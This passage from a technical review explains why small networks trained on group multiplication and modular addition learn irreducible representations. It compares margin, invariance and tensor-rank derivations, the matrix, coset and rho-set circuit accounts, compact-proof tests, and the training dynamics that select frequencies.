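For S6 the calculation can be done by hand. The optimal weighting of wrong answers puts 84 percent on those that differ from the correct answer by two disjoint swaps and 16 percent on those that differ by one or two 3-cycles. Under this weighting, the best neurons belong to the four irreps of dimension 5 and the two of dimension 10. The sign irrep, both irreps of dimension 9 and the one of dimension 16 can't appear in any maximum-margin network. Leaving them out raises the margin by 20 percent over a network in which all irreps appear and all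 wrong answers tie. Experiments by Morwani and colleagues stopped at S5 and so don't test this case.

### Irreps from invariance

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) also derives irreps, but from symmetry alone, without margins, a loss function or a training method. The network's input is a signal on the group, meaning one number for each element, and its output must not change when the group shifts the signal. The strength of a sound at one frequency is such an output, since it doesn't depend on when the sound starts.

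For a single neuron and a commutative group, the argument goes like this:

1. Shifting the input has the same effect on the output as shifting the weights the other way.
2. The output doesn't change, so the shifted weights compute the same function as the original ones.
3. Suppose that two sets of weights with the same norm can compute the same function only if they differ by a complex factor of absolute value 1. Then a shift by g multiplies all the weights by some factor c(g).
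4. Two shifts in a row multiply the weights by both factors, so c(gh) = c(g)c(h). This makes c a one-dimensional representation, and the weights are a complex wave.

For other groups, each neuron's weights are matrices, and the factor is a unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of a rotation. If the neuron can output every matrix of its size, its weights are the matrices of one irreducible representation (irrep) times a fixed matrix. If the weights are also orthonormal across all neurons, every irrep appears and the weights are the group's full Fourier transform, up to one fixed matrix per irrep.

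Nearly everything depends on the property in step 3, which Marchetti and colleagues prove for a family of polynomial models called spectral networks and for single complex neurons with suitable activations. It also holds for deep networks on commutative groups, provided the first layer has complex, orthogonal weights and the later layers treat its neurons differently from one another. Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that complex weights are unusual in practice, and they don't know whether attention has the property.

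The quadratic network for group multiplication can respect every symmetry of the multiplication table without using irreducible representations. For example, it can implement a lookup table with one-hot weights. A shift then turns the neurons for one table entry into the neurons for another, so it reorders the neurons instead of multiplying each by a factor. Symmetry alone therefore can't explain why this network uses irreducible representations. Some further preference, such as the one for small norms, is needed to rule out the lookup table.

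Marchetti and colleagues also trained spectral networks on pairs made up of a signal and a shifted copy, without telling the network what the group was. From the weights, they could read off the whole multiplication table for two commutative groups, of six and eight elements, and for S3. They could usually still do this when the data contained random noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.5. However, the loss included a term that pushed the weights towards orthonormality, so the experiment doesn't test whether ordinary training would satisfy that assumption.

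### Irreps from low tensor rank

Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025), in *Learning Words in Groups*, start from the number of neurons the task needs. They write the multiplication table as a three-dimensional array, or tensor, with a 1 at (a, b, c) if c = ab and 0 elsewhere. The rank of this tensor is the smallest number of products u_a v_b w_c that add up to it. A lookup table uses |G|² products, one for each pair (a, b), but the rank is usually much lower.

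Most of the analysis concerns a network whose neurons multiply their two inputs instead of squaring the sum. With m neurons, this network can compute all tensors of rank at most m and no others. Two quadratic neurons can compute the same function as one multiplying neuron, so a quadratic network with twice the width can implement every solution.

The multiplication tensor splits into one part per irrep, each proportional to the irrep's character χ(abc⁻¹). Computing the part for a d-dimensional irrep means multiplying d × d matrices, which takes d³ products by the schoolbook method. Strassen's method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven products instead of eight, so S3, whose irreps have dimensions 1, 1 and 2, needs at most 1 + 1 + 7 = 9 products, compared with 36 for the lookup table. Shutman and colleagues use real versions of the irreps that also cover cyclic groups, where three products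 per frequency are enough. Three products correspond to six quadratic neurons, the same number per frequency as in the smaller maximum-margin construction for modular addition.

To test whether training finds solutions this small, they trained networks with weights restricted to a single irrep. Once the number of neurons reached the theoretical value, at least one run out of 20 to 100 brought the loss close to zero. They then trained unrestricted networks. The symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon form a group of 32 elements with four irreps of dimension 1 and seven of dimension 2, so the bound is 4 + 7 × 7 = 53 products. The median loss over 20 runs was 0.013 with 32 neurons, 0.002 with 53 and 7 × 10⁻⁸ with 72. Median accuracy was already 100 percent with 32 neurons, so a network can get every answer right without computing the tensor exactly.

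The six-neuron construction for modular addition achieves both low rank and a large margin, but the two can conflict for two-dimensional irreps of other groups. One of Strassen's seven products is (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂), and a neuron that computes it can't have the form with three shared vectors that the maximum margin requires. At equal norm, this neuron has 71 percent of the best expected margin, and the neurons for the other six products have 50 percent. Strassen's method saves neurons but uses more norm. Each team's experiments suit its own theory, since Shutman and colleagues mostly used narrow networks with squared error and no penalty on the weights, while Morwani and colleagues used wide networks with a penalty.

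### Other words in a and b

The tensor approach also extends to operations such as aba, a²b or aba⁻¹, which Shutman and colleagues call words. In aba, a occurs twice, so the entries of R(aba) contain products of two entries of R(a). These products split into entries of several irreps according to the group's fusion rules, so a neuron's list for a can use a different irrep from its output list. If a letter occurs only once, its list must use the same irrep as the output. In ordinary multiplication, ab, each letter occurs once, so all three lists use the same irrep.

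The fusion rules exclude most combinations of irreps, and Shutman and colleagues turn this into upper bounds on the rank:

| Word | S4 (24 elements) | Symmetries of the octagon (16 elements) | A group of 32 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| a²b or aba | 342 | 52 | 152 |
| aba⁻¹ba²b³ab⁻¹ | 446 | 40 | 48 |
| Lookup table, any word | 576 | 256 | 1,024 |

Some of these bounds are very loose. For a²b on S4, a network with 64 multiplying neurons reached full accuracy and a loss below 10⁻⁶. The word a²b is ordinary multiplication with a² in place of a, so any solution for multiplication also works for a²b once we replace each u_a with the value of u at a². The schoolbook method for multiplication in S4 uses 1 + 1 + 8 + 27 + 27 = 64 products, so a²b needs at most 64.

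The networks also generalized from part of the table. Trained on 70 percent of the entries for aba on S4, quadratic networks with 64 neurons reached a median test accuracy of 98 percent over 20 runs.

### What each derivation leaves open

Good solutions have low rank, but that doesn't explain how training finds them. Shutman and colleagues prove that once each neuron in a multiplying network uses a single irrep, gradient descent on the full table preserves this, and neurons with different irreps no longer affect one another. They have no proof that training reaches this state from random weights, even for modular addition. Many different sets of products can also have the same rank, so rank alone doesn't determine the weights.

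The margin theorem determines more about the weights than the invariance theorem does. Each neuron's vectors x, y and z and the division of an irrep's total among its neurons can still vary, as long as the unwanted terms cancel. The theorem assumes a homogeneous network, a particular norm and a penalty close to zero, and it describes the global minimum, which training may not reach. The invariance theorem holds however the network was trained, but its assumption about the architecture excludes the networks studied here. Without orthonormal weights, it also doesn't determine which irreps appear.

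The three derivations also lead to different predictions for S6. An exact copy of the multiplication tensor and a full Fourier transform both contain all eleven irreps, but the maximum-margin network contains at most six. A wide quadratic network trained on S6 with a weak L2,3 penalty should therefore lose its sign neurons if training maximizes the margin, and keep them if training fits the tensor exactly.

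## The algorithms found inside group multiplication networks

Chughtai and colleagues, Stander and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues analyzed ReLU networks trained to multiply in S5, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. All three found neurons whose weights come from a single irrep, as the margin theorem predicts for quadratic networks. But they explain differently how the network uses these weights to get the right answer.

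All three studies use nearly the same network. It has 128 neurons, each of which adds ReLU(u_a + v_b) · w to the logits, so it differs from the quadratic network mainly in the activation. Each team trained with weight decay on 40 percent of the multiplication table, and the networks showed grokking.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues propose that the network carries out a textbook calculation from representation theory:

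1. The input weights convert a and b into the matrices R(a) and R(b) of an irrep.
2. The ReLU neurons multiply these matrices, which gives R(ab).
3. The output weights compute the trace of R(ab)R(c)⁻¹ for every answer c. This is the character χ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab.

For the cyclic group, this is the clock algorithm of Nanda and colleagues.

They tested the proposal in detail on one S5 network. Its logits correlated with the characters of only two irreps: the sign irrep (correlation 0.51) and the four-dimensional standard irrep (0.77), which permutes the entries of lists of five numbers that add up to zero. Together the two characters explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. The embeddings had rank 17 out of a possible 120, which matches the number of matrix entries in the two irreps (1 + 16). The neurons split cleanly into 7 for the sign irrep, 119 for the standard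 irrep and 2 that never fired.

Ablations gave the following losses, compared with 4.79 for guessing evenly among 120 answers:

| Change to the hidden layer | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Delete the R(ab) part for the standard irrep | 7.55 |
| Delete the R(ab) part for the sign irrep | 0.0009 |
| Replace the neurons with the entries of R(ab) | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Deleting the parts that depend on R(a) or R(b) alone made no difference.

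For the sign irrep, ReLU neurons can multiply the signs s and t of a and b through the identity |s + t| − |s − t| = 2st, using two neurons to compute each absolute value. Chughtai and colleagues don't give a similar explanation of how ReLU neurons multiply the two 4 × 4 matrices of the standard irrep. The entries of R(ab) explained only 11 percent of the variance in the standard neurons' activations, compared with 77 percent for those of R(a) and R(b).

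They recovered the matrices R(ab) from the hidden layer almost exactly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they first projected the activations onto combinations of the entries of R(ab). After that projection, the match will be close as long as the neurons cover all 16 entries.

The wider survey covered seven groups and two architectures (the one above and a transformer), with four random seeds each. On average, the irreps a network used explained at least 93 percent of its embeddings and output weights. This is strong evidence that the weights consist of irreps, but it shows much less about what the neurons do with them. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the same kind of explanation to multiplication modulo a number with no repeated prime factors, which doesn't form a group because some elements have no inverse.

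### Ruling out answers with cosets

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 larger ones on S6, the group of 720 permutations of six objects. They plotted the input values of single neurons and found only a few distinct numbers, each shared by a whole coset. They then searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6 for the one that best fit each neuron. Sorting the permutations into cosets reduced the variance for more than 99.2 percent of the neurons, and for the vast majority of those, almost no variance remained within the cosets.

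Their worked example is a neuron that tests whether ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Since b acts first, the object passes through an intermediate place:

| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_a, if a moves an object from here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| v_b, if b moves the object in place 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the two intermediate places match, ab moves the object from 5 to 1, the values cancel, and the neuron stays off. If the places differ, the sum is not zero. A positive sum activates the neuron, and its output weights lower the scores of the 24 permutations that move 5 to 1 relative to all others. The ReLU discards negative sums, so a neuron with the opposite input signs has to cover those cases.

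There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of places. Any wrong answer moves at least two objects to the wrong place, so some tests lower its score, while no test lowers the score of ab. The network thus finds the product by elimination. Every network also had at least two sign neurons, which do the same with the cosets of the even permutations.

Networks trained on S6 showed the same pattern. In both groups, the networks most often used subgroups that leave one object in place, though many used a mixture of subgroups. Some S6 networks also used two "exceptional" kinds of subgroup, which are copies of S5 and of its even permutations that don't come from fixing an object.

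Stander and colleagues removed every neuron that failed the coset criterion from each of the 128 S5 networks. Accuracy did not change in 126 of them and fell to 99 and 98 percent in the other two. The median network still had perfect accuracy after losing its 42 least coset-like neurons.

These results also offer another explanation for the match between logits and characters. The character of the standard irrep at a permutation is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus 1. If all 25 tests were perfect switches of equal strength, the score of c would be a constant plus the number of objects that c and ab move to the same place. Up to a constant, this score equals the standard character χ(abc⁻¹), even though the network would compute it without multiplying matrices. The match therefore doesn't show whether the network multiplies matrices or uses these tests.

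Stander and colleagues therefore intervened on the networks to test predictions of the coset account. For example, the account predicts that flipping the sign of both inputs is harmless, because only whether the sum is zero matters. Wu and colleagues later repeated the interventions on networks trained on addition modulo 53, which has no useful cosets because 53 is prime.

| Intervention | Mean loss, S5 | Mean loss, addition mod 53 |
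|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.071 |
| Exchange the embeddings of a and b | 4.76 | 4.15 |
| Flip the sign of one input | 22.4 | 17.2 |
| Flip the sign of both inputs | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 0.029 | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 0.0021 | 0.78 |

Every intervention either moved the loss in the same direction in both cases or left it almost unchanged in both. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is only weak evidence for it, because networks that can't use cosets pass them too.

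Stander and colleagues also found that the output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, while those of neurons for related subgroups were uncorrelated, even though these neurons often shared an irrep. They take this as evidence against the matrix account, but it is compatible with irreps because different entries of one irrep's matrices are also uncorrelated.

The coset account is also incomplete. It doesn't explain why the network learns particular values when many others would also cancel on the right coset, or why each neuron uses only one irrep. A function that is constant on cosets usually contains several irreps, but in the trained networks the values cancel all but one. Stander and colleagues guess that margin maximization may be responsible.

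### Vectors that an irrep permutes

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at which combinations of matrix entries the neurons use. Their central concept is the ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that every matrix of an irrep ρ permutes. The three corners of the triangle form a ρ-set for the triangle irrep of S3, and five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions form one for the standard irrep of S5. Wu and colleagues extracted the four corners of a tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on S4.

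In their account, each neuron has the form

u_a = x·R(a)y, v_b = −y·R(b)z, w_c = −x·R(c)z

where x and z belong to the ρ-set. The projection vector y is the same for all neurons of the circuit. Apart from the sign of z, this is the form with three shared vectors that the best quadratic neurons have. There is one neuron, or one group of neurons with the same total effect, for every pair (x, z). The circuit's score for c is therefore

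−sum over x and z of x·R(c)z · ReLU[x·R(a)y − y·R(b)z]

The matrices only permute the ρ-set, so we can replace x by R(a)x and z by R(b)⁻¹z without changing the sum. The matrices preserve angles and lengths, so a and b disappear from the ReLU, and the score becomes

−sum over x and z of x·R(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)z · ReLU[y·(x − z)]

It now depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. The correct answer's margin over the others is therefore the same on every input. At the identity, the factor x·z is largest when x = z, but the ReLU is zero for those pairs, so they don't lower the score. Wu and colleagues prove for some irreps, including the standard one, that no answer scores higher than the correct one.

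The standard irrep shows how this relates to the cosets. Take y = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), and let x and z be the corners for places 1 and 5. Then u_a is the entry of y at the place from which a moves an object to place 1, and v_b is minus the entry at the place to which b moves the object in place 5. These are precisely the values in the worked example of Stander and colleagues. The circuit's score for c, up to a constant, is

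−½ · sum over places j of |y_g(j) − y_j|, where g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹

For the correct answer, g moves nothing and the score is 0. If g swaps places 1 and 2, the score is −2. If g swaps places 1 and 5, the score is −8.

A character would give both of these errors the same score, because both are single swaps. So this circuit doesn't compute a character, but it would pass some of the tests for one. Keeping only the character's part of the logits replaces each error's score with the average for errors of its kind. For single swaps, that average is −4, so the smallest lead rises from 2 to 4 and the loss falls. Chughtai and colleagues saw the loss fall by 70 percent when they kept only the two characters, and they took this as evidence for their algorithm.

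Their network doesn't fit the simplest version of the new formula either. With five corners and a single vector y, the standard character can explain at most 57 percent of the variance in the circuit's scores, whatever the entries of y. But in their network, it explained at least 79 percent of the variance that the sign irrep left over. The network may have combined several projection vectors.

The formula also explains why an absolute value works better than a ReLU. ReLU(s) equals (s + |s|)/2, and the s terms sum to zero over the whole circuit, so replacing ReLU(s) with |s| doubles the logits. A network that already answers correctly then assigns the correct answer a higher probability. Stander and colleagues had described this effect as a strange property that the matrix account doesn't predict.

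For modular addition with a prime p, by contrast, the smallest ρ-set has p vectors, which are the corners of a regular polygon. A complete circuit would need p² neurons for a single frequency, or 12,769 for p = 113. Networks use far fewer, with a single sum over phases instead of a double sum over pairs, but as a result the correct answer's lead depends on the inputs.

### How the three properties fit together

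A neuron's list of input weights can be a combination of the matrix entries of one irrep, and it can be constant on the cosets of a subgroup. Wu and colleagues argue that it has both properties exactly when it has the form f(g) = y·R(g)x, where x is in a ρ-set and some group element other than the identity leaves x in place.

One direction is immediate. The expression y·R(g)x is a combination of entries of R(g), and it is constant on cosets because R(gh)x = R(g)x whenever h leaves x in place.

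For the other direction, suppose f is constant on the cosets gH of a subgroup H. If each coset has its own coordinate axis, the group permutes these axes, and f(g) depends only on where g moves the axis of H. This permutation representation splits into irreps, and f splits into one term y·R(g)x for each, where x is the projection of the axis of H. The projections of all the axes form a ρ-set, since the group permutes them too. If f belongs to one irrep, only the terms for that irrep can remain.

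The published proof assumes that only one term is left, which can be false if the same irrep occurs more than once in the splitting. The sum of two such terms generally doesn't have the simple form. For each irrep of S5, however, the smallest ρ-set comes from a splitting in which the irrep occurs only once. Wu and colleagues also checked directly that the neurons' coefficient matrices have rank close to one, as the simple form requires.

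Neither of the two older properties implies the other. The standard character is a combination of entries of one irrep, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity. Every subgroup is one of its own cosets, so the character isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. A list that is 1 on a subgroup and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets, but it always contains the trivial irrep and at least one other. Finding pure irreps in the weights therefore doesn't determine the algorithm. Finding that the weights are also constant on cosets doesn't determine it either, because both properties concern one neuron at a time, whereas the formula also requires all the neurons of a circuit to share y and to cover every pair (x, z).

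### Compact proofs as a test

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by turning each into a compact proof, a method they took from Gross and colleagues. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. A program takes the weights and an explanation of them and returns a lower limit on the accuracy, which must hold even if the explanation is wrong. With a good explanation, the limit is close to the true accuracy and the program takes less time than checking every input.

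For the ρ-set account, the program works as follows:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the formula exactly.
2. It computes the lead of the correct answer in this network. The lead is the same for every input, so one input is enough.
3. For each input, it calculates an upper limit on how far the real logits can deviate from the ideal ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead exceeds this limit. On those, the real network must be right.

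Checking all inputs of an S5 network takes about 128 × 120³, or 221 million, multiplications. The cost of the compact proof grows with the square of the group's size instead of the cube. The results for 100 networks trained on S5 were:

| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-set account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |

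The guarantee averaged 50.4 percent, but it was at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks and zero for most of the others. The time doesn't include finding the explanation, which involved running a fragile clustering step several times and keeping the best result.

Of the 100 networks, 45 did not follow the formula. In some, the vector y differed between neurons. These networks had higher losses and larger weight norms, which suggests that training had stopped at a poor local minimum. In others, some pairs (x, z) were missing, and Wu and colleagues speculate that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as Yip and colleagues found for modular addition. Among the other 55 networks, the mean guarantee was 91.7 percent, and replacing all the weights with their idealized versions always lowered the loss, so the weights' deviations from the formula seem to be mostly noise.

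All 100 networks had neurons with pure irreps and constant values on cosets, including the 45 that nobody can yet explain. Only the failed proofs showed that the explanation was incomplete. The formula failed more often for some other groups, including 48 percent of the networks trained on S4 and 78 percent of those trained on A5, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects.

The zero for the coset account should be interpreted more cautiously, because Wu and colleagues say that a useless guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation. To write the proof, they had to assume the worst about everything the coset account leaves open, and some of those assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. Even their own account gave a useful limit only on the accuracy, not on the loss. The zero does show that the coset account, as stated, is too incomplete to guarantee that the network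 works.

### Which irreps the networks learn

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 that differed only in their random seed. They had expected simpler irreps to win, with simplicity measured by dimension, but the results only partly agreed. Wu and colleagues suggest that the size of the smallest ρ-set matters instead, since a complete circuit needs one neuron for every pair of vectors:

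| Irrep | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons needed | How often networks learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2 | among the most often |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | among the most often |
| Five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 | less often |
| Other five-dimensional | 5 | 10 | 100 | less often |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 | less often |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 | never |

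(The sign irrep has a cheaper circuit that uses the output bias. For the second five-dimensional irrep, the published list gives a set of 12, but the subgroup named beside it has 12 elements, which makes the set 120/12 = 10.)

The two four-dimensional irreps need circuits of different sizes. The second has the same matrices as the standard irrep, but with the sign flipped for odd permutations. An odd permutation therefore moves each of the five corners to the negative of a corner, so the second irrep's ρ-set must contain the negatives too. It has 10 vectors instead of 5, and the circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

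This preference is hard to explain if training simply finds the smallest weights. The standard irrep's character is 4 at the correct answer and at most 2 at a wrong one, a value it reaches when the two answers differ by one swap. The signed version's character is also 4 at the correct answer but at most 1 at a wrong one, so its lead over wrong answers is 3, compared with 2 for the standard irrep. Chughtai and colleagues likewise found that the signed version performs better for a given weight norm, yet networks learned it less often. Adding the sign irrep at half strength raises the standard irrep's lead to 3 as well, which may be why the two so often occur together.

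The number of neurons each irrep needs best explains the extremes of the table. A complete circuit for the six-dimensional irrep wouldn't fit in a network of 128 neurons. But Chughtai and colleagues describe the three irreps in the middle as about equally common, although one needs 36 neurons and the others 100. They also varied the width from 32 to 256 neurons and saw no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned, which is surprising if a shortage of neurons determines the choice.

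Most of the 50 networks used just two irreps, while the maximum-margin quadratic network for S5 contains all six non-trivial ones. Transformers used fewer irreps than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the family of features is universal, but that chance largely determines which of them a network learns.

The networks consistently learned the sign irrep first. In the most closely studied network, it appeared around step 250 and the standard irrep around step 50,000. Higher-dimensional irreps generally came later, but not strictly in order of dimension. In one run, the test loss dropped twice, and a five-dimensional irrep formed between the two drops.

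In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove that two-layer networks with polynomial activations learn one irrep at a time if they start from vanishingly small weights and train on squared error. The order depends on how strongly each irrep is present in the vectors that encode the inputs, so a different encoding of the same group can change which irrep these networks learn first.

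## Whether gradient training reaches the predicted weights

The margin theorems describe the weights with the largest margin that an architecture allows. Gradient training starts from random weights and follows the slope of the loss, so it may end at weights with a smaller margin. General results about training give only a partial guarantee, so several groups have worked out how these particular networks change as they train.

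### Stationary points and global optima

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied homogeneous networks that train without any penalty on the weights. They assume cross-entropy or a similar loss, and they assume that at some point the loss falls low enough to guarantee a correct answer on every training example. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. The weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches the stationary points of this problem:

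minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every example

This is equivalent to the maximum-margin problem, restated as finding the smallest norm at a given margin. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction of the weights converges to one such point rather than moving among several indefinitely. Their result is for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Lyu and Li's result also covers small finite steps if the activation is smooth, as the quadratic activation is.

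At a stationary point, no small change to the weights improves the margin to first order, but the point may not be a maximum. In the two-bit parity task, the largest L2 margin is 0.385, reached with one neuron of type A and one of type B. With two copies of each, all of the same size, every neuron has norm ½ and the margin is 1.089 × 2 × ⅛ = 0.272. This network is a stationary point because every neuron already has the best shape and a little extra norm helps each of them equally. But it isn't a local maximum, because moving some norm from one copy of A to the other, and doing the same for B, raises the sum of the cubed norms for each type, which raises the margin on all four examples.

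In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) prove that gradient flow can converge to a stationary point of the margin-maximization problem that isn't a local maximum. They construct a dataset on which this happens with positive probability when a two-layer ReLU network starts from random weights. If every neuron receives a nonzero input on every example and no weights are shared, gradient flow converges to a local maximum, though perhaps not a global one. Their results cover linear and ReLU networks and leave the case of quadratic activations open.

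Convergence is also very slow. For ν = 3, Lyu and Li show that the norm grows like the cube root of the logarithm of the training time, so doubling the norm requires raising the training time to the eighth power. They sped this up in their experiments on handwritten digits by increasing the learning rate as the loss fell, and Morwani and colleagues later used the same method.

### Which norm the optimizer prefers

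Lyu and Li's theorem is about the L2 norm, while the margin theorems for quadratic networks use the L2,3 norm. However, if a modular addition network attains the maximum L2,3 margin and its neurons all have the same norm, it is also a stationary point of the L2 problem, by the same reasoning as in the parity example. Training without a penalty could therefore end at such a network.

A balanced network need not stay balanced, because one large neuron can replace several similar neurons at a lower L2 norm. He et al. report that quadratic networks often become unbalanced in training. A few neurons whose phases happen to start well aligned grow much faster than the others and dominate the output. They attribute this to the growth rates that squaring produces and suggest normalizing the gradient steps as a remedy.

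Many of the experiments use AdamW, which combines adaptive step sizes with weight decay. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) shows that AdamW can converge only to stationary points of a problem that limits the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute value of any weight. Such a limit would not favor pure waves in a quadratic network. A neuron's expected margin is linear in each weight, so under this limit it is highest when every weight is at one of the two extreme values, whereas a cosine also takes values in between.

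Yet He and colleagues trained with AdamW and found weights that match cosines almost perfectly. The optimizer's long-run bias toward a particular norm therefore can't fully explain the cosines. In their analysis, the cosines originate much earlier in training, while the weights are still small.

### How one frequency wins inside a neuron

The analysis covers quadratic neurons that use the same weights for both inputs, the full addition table, gradient flow and very small starting weights. At the start, all logits are close to zero, so the network assigns each answer a probability of about 1/p. To first order, the cross-entropy loss is then a constant minus the sum, over the whole table, of

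(score of the correct answer) − (average score of all answers)

This sum equals the expected class-weighted margin from the proof of the margin theorem, up to a constant factor. Early training therefore increases the quantity that single-frequency neurons maximize. However, this quantity is an average over the examples, so it does not measure the margin on the worst one.

Because the sum is linear in the neurons' outputs, each neuron at first changes independently of the others. The Fourier transform also separates the frequencies within a neuron. For one frequency, let α be the height of the input wave, β the height of the output wave and D the misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. Then

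- dα/dt ≈ 2p · αβ · cos D
- dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D
- dD/dt ≈ −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D

(He and colleagues print a minus sign before α²/β in the main text. Their equations for the separate phases, and the appendix, give a plus.)

Under the last equation, D moves toward 0, the value required by the phase rule of the margin theorem. Under the other two, the waves grow when D is below 90 degrees and shrink when it is above. Suppose α and β start out equal and D starts at 150 degrees. The output wave first shrinks by about 12 percent, until D reaches 90 degrees, and then grows. When D reaches 1 degree, the output wave is only 2.5 times its original height. The phases can therefore align while the weights are still small, as the approximation requires.

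All frequencies in a neuron grow at the same time without affecting one another, but a small head start becomes decisive. Once the phases are aligned and α has settled at √2 times β, the equation for β becomes dβ/dt ≈ 2pβ². A wave with twice the height grows four times as fast. The table follows two aligned frequencies, one of which starts 10 percent lower:

| Height of the leading wave | Height of the other wave | Ratio |
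|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 8.9 | 112 |

He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate a neuron. They prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start with the same height, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably dominates. The time this takes is roughly proportional to log p divided by the product of p and the starting scale. In their simulations, where the heights varied too, frequencies that started higher also had an advantage.

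Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this analysis assumes Fourier waves are the right way to decompose the weights. They start from the training data instead. For a fixed first input a, they put the probability of each combination of second input and answer in a p × p matrix. On the full table, this matrix is a cyclic shift by a places, divided by p. These matrices appear in the leading term of the gradient, and the Fourier waves are the only vectors that every shift simply multiplies by a number. The resulting equations are nearly the same, but they have separate input weights and a term for weight decay. This derivation is cleaner and shows that the waves come from the structure of the addition table, though it still requires small starting weights.

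### From quadratic neurons to ReLU

He and colleagues ran their main experiment on a network of 512 ReLU neurons with p = 23, so the quadratic theory doesn't apply to it directly. To show that the theory is still relevant, they replaced the activation after training and tested the network again:

| Activation at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | 100% |
| Absolute value, x², x⁴ or x⁸ | 100% |
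| x | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.6% |

Guessing would give 4.3 percent. The trained weights therefore work with any of the tested activations that give the same output for x and −x, and fail with those whose output only changes sign. As in Wu and colleagues' group circuits, only the absolute-value part of ReLU remains when neurons with evenly spread phases are summed. This explains why a quadratic activation can replace ReLU at test time, but it doesn't prove that the two lead to the same training path.

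For ReLU, He and colleagues calculate the gradient at weights that are already pure waves. The gradient mostly reinforces the existing frequency, but it also adds multiples of that frequency, in amounts that fall off with the square of the multiple. (Their proposition limits the output weights to odd multiples, but in their proof and experiment this limit applies to the input weights.) These added frequencies support Edelman and colleagues' suspicion that ReLU itself makes the waves less pure. The one at twice the main frequency resembles the small second wave that Yip and colleagues found in transformers.

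### How the neurons add up to a correct network

Early in training, each neuron settles on a frequency independently of the others. In the margin theorem, the network must use every frequency to maximize its margin on the worst example. In He and colleagues' account, random initialization makes it very likely that every frequency appears. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, each frequency dominates in about 47 neurons, and the probability that any frequency is missing is negligible. Random starting phases also spread the neurons around the circle, so most unwanted terms cancel.

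If every frequency has equally many neurons of equal size and the phases cancel exactly, the score of answer c is proportional to

−1 + (p/2) · [c = a + b] + (p/4) · [c = 2a] + (p/4) · [c = 2b]

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds mod p and 0 otherwise. For p = 23 and two different inputs, the correct answer scores 10.5, the false peaks at 2a and 2b score 4.75 each, and the other 20 answers score −1. If the inputs are equal, all three peaks coincide and the correct answer scores 22. The network is therefore always right, and larger weights make it as confident as one likes.

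But this network isn't a maximum-margin network in the sense of Morwani and colleagues, whose theorem requires all wrong answers to tie. The correct answer leads by p/4 on the hardest examples, while its lead averaged over all examples and wrong answers is p/2. Since that average can't exceed the maximum margin, this network's margin is at most half the maximum for any p. It falls short because its inputs share weights, which the theorem doesn't require.

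He and colleagues also tested how much the variety of frequencies matters. They built networks by hand with 128 neurons of fixed size, p = 23 and evenly spread phases:

| Number of frequencies | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 (all) | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With all 11 frequencies but phases confined to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than guessing (3.14). These results agree with the margin theorem's description of a good network at a given size. They don't show that training pushes networks toward this variety of frequencies and phases, since a wide network already has it at random initialization.

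### A grokking run in three stages

With the full table there is nothing left to generalize to, so He and colleagues also trained a network on 75 percent of the pairs, with a strong weight decay of 2.0. They divide the run into three stages:

| Stage | Steps | Weight norm | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | up to about 2,200 | rises quickly | reaches about 70% |
| Loss and weight decay both active | about 2,200 to 10,000 | still rises | approaches 100% |
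| Weight decay dominant | after about 10,000 | falls | slowly reaches 100% |

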